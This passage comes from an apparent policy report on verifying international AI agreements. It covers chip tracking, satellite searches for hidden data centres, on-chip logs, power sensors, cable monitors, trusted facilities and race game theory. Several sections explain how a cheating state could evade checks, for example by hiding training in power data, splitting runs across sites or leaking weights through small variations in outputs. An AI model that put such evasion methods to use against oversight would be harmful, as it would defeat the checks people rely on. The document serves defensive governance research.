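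A chip's response time could also help to prove where it is. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, describes a method based on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip an encrypted challenge, and the chip answers at once. A signal can travel at most 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server. This might show that the chip is in the right region, but not in the right building. The chip also needs an internet connection, and a missing reply proves little because chips often fail.

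A stricter design would make each chip stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, so a stolen chip would soon be useless. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that today's chips are secure enough for this. They mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. They calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

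### Chips that have already gone astray

American export controls have been a rough test of chip tracking, and smugglers have got many chips past them. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000. Even 10,000 chips would be enough to fill the hidden site in the example. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, partly by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

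This record probably overstates how many chips would go undeclared under a treaty. The United States had no directory of chip owners, and China had not promised to help. Under an agreement, China would have to declare smuggled chips, and its police could look for them. But if the Chinese government wanted a secret reserve, the obvious chips to use first would be those the seller's government had already lost track of.

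Factory records can mislead too, because they may give the right number of chips but the wrong customer. TSMC filled orders from other firms for processors that ended up with Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions, without knowing who the real customer was. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington institute, later put the number of these processors at more than two million.

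China also makes its own AI chips, mostly designed by Huawei. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 that year. That is far fewer than TSMC makes, and each chip is weaker than Nvidia's best, but 5% of 200,000 would still be 10,000 chips. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

A secret chip factory is a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to hide, and will probably remain so for some years. The equipment inside may be easier to hide. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the type of machine that only ASML sells, though the prototype had not yet produced working chips.

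The existing stock of chips is probably the largest gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, a hundred times as many as in the example. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

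Beijing might worry about the world's stock of AI chips more than Washington would, because American companies own most of it. If the United States had 15 million chips and declared 99% of them, the undeclared 1% would be 150,000 chips. Harack and colleagues find some reassurance in the stock being finite, since every chip inspectors account for leaves fewer for a secret project.

### Looking for the building

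A data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this sign fades as a site gets smaller:

- With 10,000 H100s, the site needs large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few buildings of that size have anything similar.
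- With 1,000, it can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- With 100, it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above 10 MW. Their main evidence is one open-source project, whose program for sorting satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the companies that built the data centres in the test were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government did try, nobody could rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

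Researchers disagree about how much to rely on satellite images to find hidden data centres. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that sites with more than 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that the authorities could locate large data centres within days or weeks. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a country could put a data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of building. They add that hiding a site in these ways would involve more contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

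Satellites already help check companies' claims about known sites. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, found that announcements about data centres in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates did not match the activity visible on the ground. Finding every site is much harder. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the world's frontier chips, though it looked only for large ones. It told 404 Media, in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

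*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared cameras as particularly promising, because chips give off a lot of heat. A country might try to evade them by putting its chips in the sea. Teague and colleagues found that infrared cameras would probably miss an underwater site with 100,000 chips unless the water was shallow and calm. A single submarine cable could carry enough power for the site, and seawater would cool the chips.

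Repairs would be the main difficulty with a data centre on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the system stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Technicians couldn't enter a sealed steel capsule underwater to replace a cable. The builders would also need a shipyard that can make pressure hulls and one of the 20 to 30 ships in the world that can lay a large power cable. Other countries can watch both the shipyards and the ships. Teague and colleagues think a country that cheated would be more likely to build underground or inside a disguised factory.

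Electricity records are another clue, because a data centre draws roughly the same power day and night while most businesses use less at night. But aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, so a steady 10 MW would give inspectors a reason to visit but wouldn't prove that the site was a data centre. Inspectors would also need the records, which the suspected government may control. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing a country's declared data centres with a map of its power grid, although few governments would willingly give a rival that map. A determined cheat could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much as a few hundred megawatts.

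All these methods work less well if developers can spread one training run over many buildings. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would have the same total capacity as the site in the example, and none would need unusual cooling. Developers now gain speed by keeping their chips close together, but Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which they would lose little speed by splitting them up. Inspectors would then have to depend much more on chip records and on people.

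### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own if it worked perfectly. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Most of this equipment checks what declared chips are doing. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. These can also expose hidden sites.

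The more people work on a secret project, the more there are who could report it to inspectors. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on its Gemini models. If 300 people knew about a secret data centre and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 95% chance of at least one report that year. But real conspirators do not act independently, because a government would choose loyal people, watch them and punish anyone who talked. Those who knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme kept silent for a long time.

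To make staff more likely to report a secret project, Baker and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face meetings with inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. These measures need no new technology, so governments could introduce them sooner than secure chips. They may become less effective as AI takes over more of the research, because a secret project would need fewer engineers. It would still need people to build the site and replace broken parts.

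Harack and colleagues are more sceptical and would not let an agreement rest on personnel checks alone. They also see a problem with spying, because a government that learns of a violation from an agent or a hacked computer may keep quiet to protect its source, and so can't easily persuade others that the other side cheated.

### When the same chips can do more

Better training methods would make the 10,000 hidden chips more dangerous every year. If methods became twice as efficient each year, the same 100-day run would achieve as much after one year as 7 × 10^25 operations do today. After four years the figure would be 5.5 × 10^26, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4. The real pace may be faster. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months over the previous decade. At that rate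 the hidden run would reach the Grok 4 estimate in just over two and a half years.

The cheat could instead use the improvement to shrink the site. Work that takes 10,000 chips today would take 5,000 next year and 1,250 in three years. By then, the site would need little more cooling equipment than a hospital. Governments could halve the legal ceiling every year to keep pace, but they would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail. They expect chip tracking and the supervision of known sites to hold up better, since both deal with chips one at a time.

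Better hardware adds to the problem. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the work a chip can do per watt grows by about 1.6 times a year. If methods also double in efficiency each year, the combined gain is 3.2 times a year, so in two years a 13 MW site could do what takes about 130 MW now. But a cheating country would have to obtain new chips to benefit from the better hardware, and good tracking at the factory would deny it most of them.

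Baker and colleagues accept that limits on compute probably won't hold back any given capability forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments have time to understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread. This approach makes sense for hacking, where defenders can use the time to repair their software, but it offers less to people who think no defence against superintelligence is possible.

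### What no search would find

Counting chips would not reveal copied model weights, and Shavit acknowledges that people could run a forbidden model on consumer hardware. A country could also start from a stolen model and skip most of the training. In 29 days, a single container of 100 chips could reach the limit MIRI's draft sets on further training.

Small experiments are just as hard to see, because a team testing ideas on a few dozen chips uses no more electricity than many ordinary businesses. Shavit leaves such work out of his plan because policing it would mean watching what people do on their own computers. If one of those experiments produces a better training method, a researcher may be able to email it to a colleague as a few pages of code, and the next secret training run will need fewer chips.

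## Could inspectors tell what declared chips are used for?

Even if a country declared every chip it owned and let inspectors visit every data centre, the visits alone would not show whether the chips were training a new model or running a finished one for its users, which engineers call inference. Chips look and sound much the same during both. To tell the two apart, inspectors need information about the calculations themselves, which the owner wants to protect. A rival who copied a company's training code or model weights would get for free what may have cost billions of dollars to develop, and some of the chips may be used for military work.

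Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let an inspector learn one fact and little else, as the inspectors at Votkinsk could X-ray part of a missile without entering the factory. Baker and colleagues divide the job into three questions: whether the chips did the work the owner declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, and whether the same chips did anything else. Inspectors need a decent answer to all three, because a country that meant to cheat would exploit whichever one they were worst at answering.

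### Chips that keep a log

Shavit's proposal starts with the chip, which holds a piece of the model's weights in its memory during training. Firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, would interrupt the work at random moments, save a copy of that piece, and compute a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. The owner would keep the copy, and inspectors would see only the hash.

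The developer would also have to keep a transcript of each training run, listing the data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model. After picking a chip, inspectors would confirm its serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The owner would then have to produce a transcript of a training run that results in weights with those hashes. A genuine transcript shows how many operations the run took and what kind of data it used.

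A large training run uses many chips at once, so inspectors could check a sample. Shavit considers a run of about 10^25 operations in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. About 1,300 of these chips could finish the run in 30 days. To have a 90% chance of catching it within a month of its end, inspectors would have to examine roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

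The number of inspectors needed is proportional to the number of chips and inversely proportional to the size of the run. The 20 million chips that Epoch AI has counted would require about 460 inspectors. Enforcing the 10^24 ceiling in MIRI's draft would require about 4,600.

The plan needs firmware that the chip's owner cannot secretly replace, and many existing chips lack the security features for this. Chips used for climate modeling have no AI model weights to log, so Shavit would at first exempt some chips, which would leave a gap in the monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium and puts it one to five years away.

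### Re-running part of the training

A developer could hand over a false transcript, so inspectors need a way to test it. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original and might not show whether the transcript is accurate. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two properly conducted runs that start from different random weights produce different, equally valid models. But a few training steps give almost the same result every time if they start from the same weights and use the same data in the same order.

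Inspectors would therefore choose two neighbouring versions of the model from the transcript. On a computer they trusted, they would train the earlier version on the declared data and compare the result with the later one. They would have to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can produce slightly different numbers on different chips, or on one chip if it does the steps in a different order. *Hawkeye* (2026) is about reproducing these differences. Inspectors would accuse honest developers if they allowed too little difference, but might pass a false transcript if they allowed too much.

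Researchers have already fooled early versions of this test, and Shavit acknowledges that nobody has proved any version secure. He suggests requiring developers to submit a hash of their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know what weights the run will produce. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a working system of this kind, built to help scientists trust one another's results. The software fingerprints the model after each update, links the fingerprints into a chain that nobody can later alter without being noticed, and repeats a few randomly chosen updates. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On a 2-billion-weight model, it added up to 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. Shavit thought developers would accept a 1% overhead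 much more easily than 20%, so the software probably needs to become faster.

The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with checking software running on its own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but it is much less so for a government with skilled hackers. Cryptographic proofs could remove much of the need for trust, but they still require too much computation for routine training of large models, according to *OVIG* (2026).

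### How many records would inspectors have to check?

The arithmetic of searching for missing chips also applies to false records. If 1% of a developer's records are false, each record that inspectors pick at random has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance that 300 of them are all genuine is:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The inspectors would miss the cheating about 5% of the time. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well on ten million records as on a hundred thousand. Catching rarer falsehoods takes more checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching a developer who falsifies one record in a thousand.

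The sum makes several assumptions:

- The owner can't predict or influence which records the inspectors pick.
- The owner can't change a record after they pick it. Hashes lodged in advance would ensure this.
- Inspectors always recognise a false record. If they recognised only half of them, the chance of missing the cheating would rise from 5% to 22%.
- Every job has a record. Work that the owner never wrote down cannot turn up in a sample.

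Whether 1% cheating is tolerable depends on the limit. A site with 200,000 H100s can do about 7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. If each record covers an equal amount of work, 1% of the records cover 7 × 10^24 operations, seven times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. Inspectors would need about 2,100 checks to have a 95% chance of catching 10^24 hidden operations at such a site. If the ceiling were 10^27, they could ignore 10^24 hidden operations.

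### Watching the cables

Inspectors could check whether a site does unrecorded work by monitoring all the data that enters and leaves it. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send inspectors only the hashes, while the owner stored the traffic. Inspectors would later pick hashes at random, and the owner would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that the declared jobs would have generated it. Passive splitters on the optical fibres would let each side see what the other's equipment was sending, so neither would have to trust the other's processors.

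The device should make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, though it would not stop the work itself. Some information could still leak, because small variations in a model's answers can carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Inspectors could prevent most of this leakage if developers made their models' answers exactly repeatable, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for this. Nobody has built the device, but its designers think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months.

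Baker and colleagues also propose putting monitors on the cables inside a data centre. During training, chips constantly exchange results, and inspectors could check whether a random sample of this traffic fits the declared job. They would learn far more from the traffic than from hashes from the outer cables, but it includes parts of the model, so the owner would need stronger protection against spying.

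Governments could instead limit how fast the chips can communicate. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to share data continually, while chips that answer users' questions can work in much smaller groups. If each group had only a slow link to the others, the site could still serve customers but would be poor at large-scale training. Inspectors would need to examine only the network equipment and would learn almost nothing about the calculations. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such restrictions. These limits will be less effective if developers find efficient ways to train over slow connections, and they would also prevent some training that the agreement allowed.

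### Measuring the power supply

About once a second during training, chips calculate hard and then draw less power while they exchange results. Several teams have tested whether inspectors could recognise training from electrical measurements alone.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Accuracy fell when they disguised training runs, but an extra rule recovered most of the loss.

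That software learns from examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach, also on one H200, which records what a chip's permitted work looks like and flags anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 200,000 chips would raise more than 22,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them at once.

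The method also depends on the original recordings being genuine. If the chip was secretly training when inspectors recorded its "permitted" work, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and test the monitor on known examples of training, though these tests would expose only some of these failures.

One meter for a whole building would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that such a meter could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% rate of false alarms. The most effective disguise they tried hid training from most five-minute checks, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required two to nearly four times as much compute for the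 same result. The power data came from a simulation, so someone still needs to test the method at a real data centre.

Inspectors could also use power readings to audit a site. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses them to calculate an upper limit on how much hidden work a site could have done. Inspectors would add up the declared jobs and ask about any large remainder. But even if they could account for 99% of the work at a site with 200,000 chips, the remaining 1% would equal 2,000 chips running full time.

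The meters may not stay useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. In the later stages of training, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which uses the same kind of calculation as answering a user. Developers can also get better results from a finished model without further training by letting it work longer on each problem.

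Owners have their own reason to be wary of sensors, since a fast sensor beside every chip could be used to spy on them. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have reconstructed a model's design from chips' electrical and magnetic signals. A slow meter at the building's power input should reveal less.

### Chips that enforce the rules

All of these methods detect a violation after it has started, but chips could also be designed to block forbidden work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a system for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes the components. A separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip would check each job against the agreed rules. A secure enclosure would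 protect both from tampering, and encryption would control which chips could join a cluster. The rules might stop a training run once it reached 10^25 operations. Inspectors would check the enclosures and the rules, and the owner's data would never have to leave the machine.

Whoever controls the rules could shut down another country's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. They also describe a weaker arrangement, in which chips must regularly get a licence from the owner's own equipment, and inspectors can see these licences but not block them. China and the United States would both find that easier to accept, since neither could shut down the other's data centres.

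The chips would also have to become much more secure. Intel reported that people found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in broadly similar security features made by Intel and its competitor AMD. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the flexible system as at an early stage of design. Once the design was finished, manufacturers would still have to modify or replace millions of chips, which would probably take years.

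### A facility that both sides trust

Several of the methods eventually require the owner to show someone the real training data and model weights. Shavit proposes doing this in a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips with no connection to the outside world.

In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies the computers and makes sure nobody has tampered with them. The inspected side controls the outer room, where it blocks radio signals, supervises the operators and searches people as they leave. The owner brings in the records, and the computers check that they match the hashes lodged earlier. The computers then re-run the chosen stretches of training and test the finished model. Only a very short result leaves the room, ideally "pass" or "fail".

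A yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so nobody could steal a model by asking a few thousand questions. But the answer to one well-chosen question could reveal something valuable, such as whether a company uses a particular training method. The model's owner would want to approve the questions in advance, but a dishonest owner who saw them could prepare a model to pass.

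The computers must also reproduce the original calculations closely. If a Chinese company trained its model on Huawei chips, American inspectors would need Huawei chips they trusted, or software that imitated them precisely.

In at least one relevant pilot, the British AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, to run a confidential safety test. They relied on features in existing chips that keep data encrypted while a program uses it. But the partners wanted the test to succeed, and Baker and colleagues expect that determined hackers could break the current versions of these features.

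### How soon could inspectors use these methods?

| Method | What it would show | What the owner would reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs on chips | That a sampled chip worked on a declared run | Hashes, and the full record if challenged | One to five years away, by one estimate |
| Re-running samples | That a declared run happened as described | The training record, inside a secure facility | Works on models with up to 2 billion weights, but not proved secure against a state |
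| Monitors on outer cables | That data leaving the site matches the declared work | Hashes, and sampled data inside a secure facility | A design, with a demonstration possible in months |
| Limits on links | That the chips are badly suited to large-scale training | The site's network layout | Simple in principle, but weaker if training needs fewer fast links |
| Power sensors | That training is probably happening, and roughly how much work the site did | Power readings | Tested on single chips, and in simulation for whole sites |
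| Hardware that enforces rules | That the chips cannot do forbidden work | Very little | Early design, probably years from wide use |
| Trusted facility | That a declared model and its history meet the rules | A short result, if both sides' precautions work | A pilot between cooperating organisations |

Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about declared sites because inspectors who can't tell what the chips are doing can demand that the owner switch them off, and it is easy to check that a chip has no power. A complete halt at known sites would therefore be easier to verify than a mild limit. But while the chips are off, the owner also loses their ordinary medical, scientific and commercial work, so governments would be reluctant to use this option.

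Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. More than three years after Shavit published his plan, the technical results still come from single chips, small models and simulations. Two governments that signed an agreement in 2027 would probably have to start with on-site inspectors, building-level power meters and interviews, and set the limits loosely enough for those methods to detect a serious violation.

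### A speed limit on self-improvement

The methods above check individual jobs, but a rate of self-improvement is the combined result of thousands of jobs. Sinha wrote in The New Indian Express that a limit on that rate requires "a speedometer nobody has built".

A cap on research compute would be hard to check because an AI agent does much the same calculations whether it is writing software for a bank or for its own successor. Inspectors would have to find out who requested the work and where the results went. That information is in company records and employees' memories, which is why evaluators inside the company would matter so much.

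Hashes could help inspectors check Amodei's waiting period. Each hash identifies a model exactly, so if research computers logged the hash of every model they ran, inspectors could search the logs for the new model's hash. But a slightly retrained copy would have a different hash, so inspectors would also need a way to recognise closely related models.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers inspecting research directly, beginning with the organisations that have the most expertise and resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Inspectors would know roughly where to look, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and few people can currently advance the frontier. But an audit of a large site might miss 2,000 chips' worth of work, which would be plenty for small experiments.

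### A ban on a capability

If two governments banned models that help people make biological weapons, inspectors could test each declared model in the trusted facility. Hashes would confirm that the tested model was the one the company used. If the model gave dangerous help, that would be clear evidence of a violation, but passing the test would be weaker evidence of compliance, because the developer might later bring out the dangerous skill with better instructions or a little more training.

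The rule would also have to say which tests count. Baker and colleagues warn that a low score on a particular test may not mean a model is safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI researchers say they would have preferred to base their limits on what a model can do, but their draft relies mainly on counting compute. A practical agreement might use compute to decide which models inspectors should test, and the results to decide which of those models companies may release.

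### Human control over military action

None of the methods in the table would help much in checking compliance with the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen. They are designed for thousands of chips working for months, but software that selects targets may need only a few chips, perhaps inside a vehicle. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might be able to check limits on large models specialised for war, for example by looking for weapons data in the training records, but they add that small models may be enough for many military tasks.

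The understanding also covers how people behave, and no sensor can tell whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation or approved it automatically. Armed forces could record each approval, give the other side a hash of the record, and reveal the record itself after a disputed attack. The hash would prove that nobody had changed the record since, but not that the record was true in the first place. This arrangement would also require two rival armies to discuss their command systems in some detail, which neither is keen to do. For now, each government would learn that the other had violated the understanding mainly from intelligence, a defector or the wreckage after an attack.

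## Why would a rival agree, and what would keep it from cheating?

A government has reason to accept limits on AI if it expects to do better under them than in a race. The government also has to believe that its rival will comply, or that it would discover a breach in time to respond. The decision depends heavily on how much leaders value being first compared with avoiding a disaster.

### A small model of the choice

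The numbers here are only an illustration. Two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The first to build it wins a prize, W = 10. Racing causes a loss of control with probability p, and each country then loses D = 20. A country that races while the other pauses can expect W − pD. If both pause, each gets B = 4.

At p = 0.2, racing alone is worth 10 − 4 = 6, which is more than the 4 from a joint pause. At p = 0.4, racing alone is worth 10 − 8 = 2, so the joint pause is better. The two options are equal at p = 0.3.

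Suppose that if both countries race, each has an even chance of winning the prize, so each can expect 5 − 20p. A country that pauses while its rival races gets no prize but still shares in any disaster, so it can expect −20p.

| Outcome for one country | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the rival pauses | 6 | 2 |
| Both pause | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | −3 |
| It pauses while the rival races | −4 | −8 |

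At p = 0.2, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Game theorists call this a "prisoner's dilemma". At p = 0.4, a country should pause if its rival will pause, but it should still race if its rival will race, because racing then gives it −3 and pausing gives it −8. Two governments that both think racing is reckless may therefore race because each fears the other will. With these numbers, a government should pause only if it is at least 71% confident that its rival will too.

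A good chance of detection helps in both cases, provided it comes before the cheat has won. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other country to rejoin the race on equal terms. At p = 0.2, cheating is then worth 6 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, so honesty is the better choice when the chance of detection is above 40%. At p = 0.4, an 80% chance of detection cuts the confidence each government needs from 71% to about 14%.

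Both the dangers of an AI race and the benefits of winning it are disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds the risk that a race starts a war, because it would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and leave them unsure who was ahead. The paper also mentions analysts who think the benefits of winning are smaller than they look. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, argues that other countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

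### Four kinds of race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), analyses a more detailed version of this choice. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

In their model one country may be ahead. A country that races and wins runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. A country that pauses runs no such risk but is less likely to win. The model sorts the contest into four situations:

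- Safe Harmony: both countries pause, because each fears catastrophe enough.
- Trust: each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects a race.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, but the country behind races to overtake it.
- Preemption: both race.

The illustration above is Preemption at p = 0.2 and Trust at p = 0.4. Roussel and colleagues' thresholds follow from their model's payoffs, although one intermediate line of their published algebra is wrong. If the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable, the thresholds give these results:

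| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning safely | Two equal rivals | A leader with a 90% chance of winning a contest on equal terms |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 1 to 1.6 | Preemption | Subversion |
| 1.6 to 3.7 | Trust | Subversion |
| 3.7 to 8.9 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| More than 8.9 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A clear leader will pause even at a fairly low estimate of the danger, since it will probably win anyway. The outcome depends on whether the country behind joins the pause. If the leader pauses, an equal rival will join once it considers catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A country very far behind will join only at about 4.2 times, because it would almost certainly lose if both sides proceeded carefully and so has more reason to gamble.

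Making defeat less terrible also helps. If the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets, the figure for equal rivals falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence has about the same effect, since racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

The model is heavily simplified. It has only two countries, which each choose once, and the 15% is a rough figure based on surveys of experts. It also treats a pause as a slower, safer way to superintelligence, so one of the countries still wins the prize. A government asked to give up superintelligence for decades, as in MIRI's draft, would have less reason to agree than the countries in the model.

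Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of catastrophe is rising, which would make a pause more likely. But their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls, Biden's cancelled executive order and the early summits. Little of it concerns the leaders of China, which is behind in AI.

### What do Chinese leaders believe?

Xi mentioned AI "loss of control" in a July 2026 speech. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, calls this his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically. It adds that Chinese officials use "control" to mean several things, including political control and a preference for Chinese technology, and that it is unclear whether they worry about AI systems pursuing their own goals.

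Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that hostile uses of AI could "directly threaten China's political security", for instance through deepfakes that spread political rumours. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that he also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model as new threats. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told Infobae that Beijing sees AI safety in terms of rivalry, not as a shared mission.

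Chen's fears could push China toward a joint pause or toward racing. If he worries that AI could escape anyone's control, he has a reason to want a pause. But if he worries mainly about American models breaking into Chinese networks, falling behind looks more dangerous and racing more attractive. The article, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, opens by calling AI the main arena of global technological competition.

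*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites an American official who said that Chen's warning accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in the same article that China was closely watching incidents such as the Hugging Face attack and seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it fell behind. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security accepted that the Communist Party would hate an uncontrollable AI, but thought it a "huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would want to negotiate about it, especially from a position of weakness.

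Remler's doubt fits the Leuven model, in which a country far behind needs a much stronger fear of catastrophe before it will pause. But Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In public, Beijing emphasizes using AI throughout the economy more than it emphasizes frontier research. American officials, however, point out that groups linked to China have tried to steal or copy the leading American models, which suggests China wants the same capabilities.

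### What do American leaders believe?

Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax" in September, two months before he talked about joint guardrails. On the day of Xi's White House visit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted this too, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Xi then put AI first among the subjects he wanted to discuss. The same article describes Trump's advisers as divided over regulation, with Bessent favouring modest, voluntary guardrails.

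Senior American officials also doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement with China. This objection needs a different answer from Trump's. In the small model, someone who thinks the danger is a hoax sets p close to zero and will want to race even if inspections are perfect, though more incidents might change his mind. Someone who accepts the danger but expects China to cheat undetected would need better inspections before agreeing to limits.

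Each government also has to convince the other that its fear is real. Speeches about keeping humans in control of AI are weak evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would make them too. Delaying a valuable model would be stronger evidence, because the government would give up the model's benefits during the delay.

### Should Washington widen its lead first?

The Leuven model partly supports Amodei's argument for tightening chip controls now and negotiating later. In the model, a longer lead makes the leading country more willing to pause, but it also makes the country behind less willing to join.

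The incentive to keep racing may be easy to outweigh, though. In the Leuven model, a country with only a 1% chance of winning a careful contest would raise its chance to about 4% by racing while the leader pauses. That is a large relative gain but a small absolute one, so a modest reward for pausing could be worth more.

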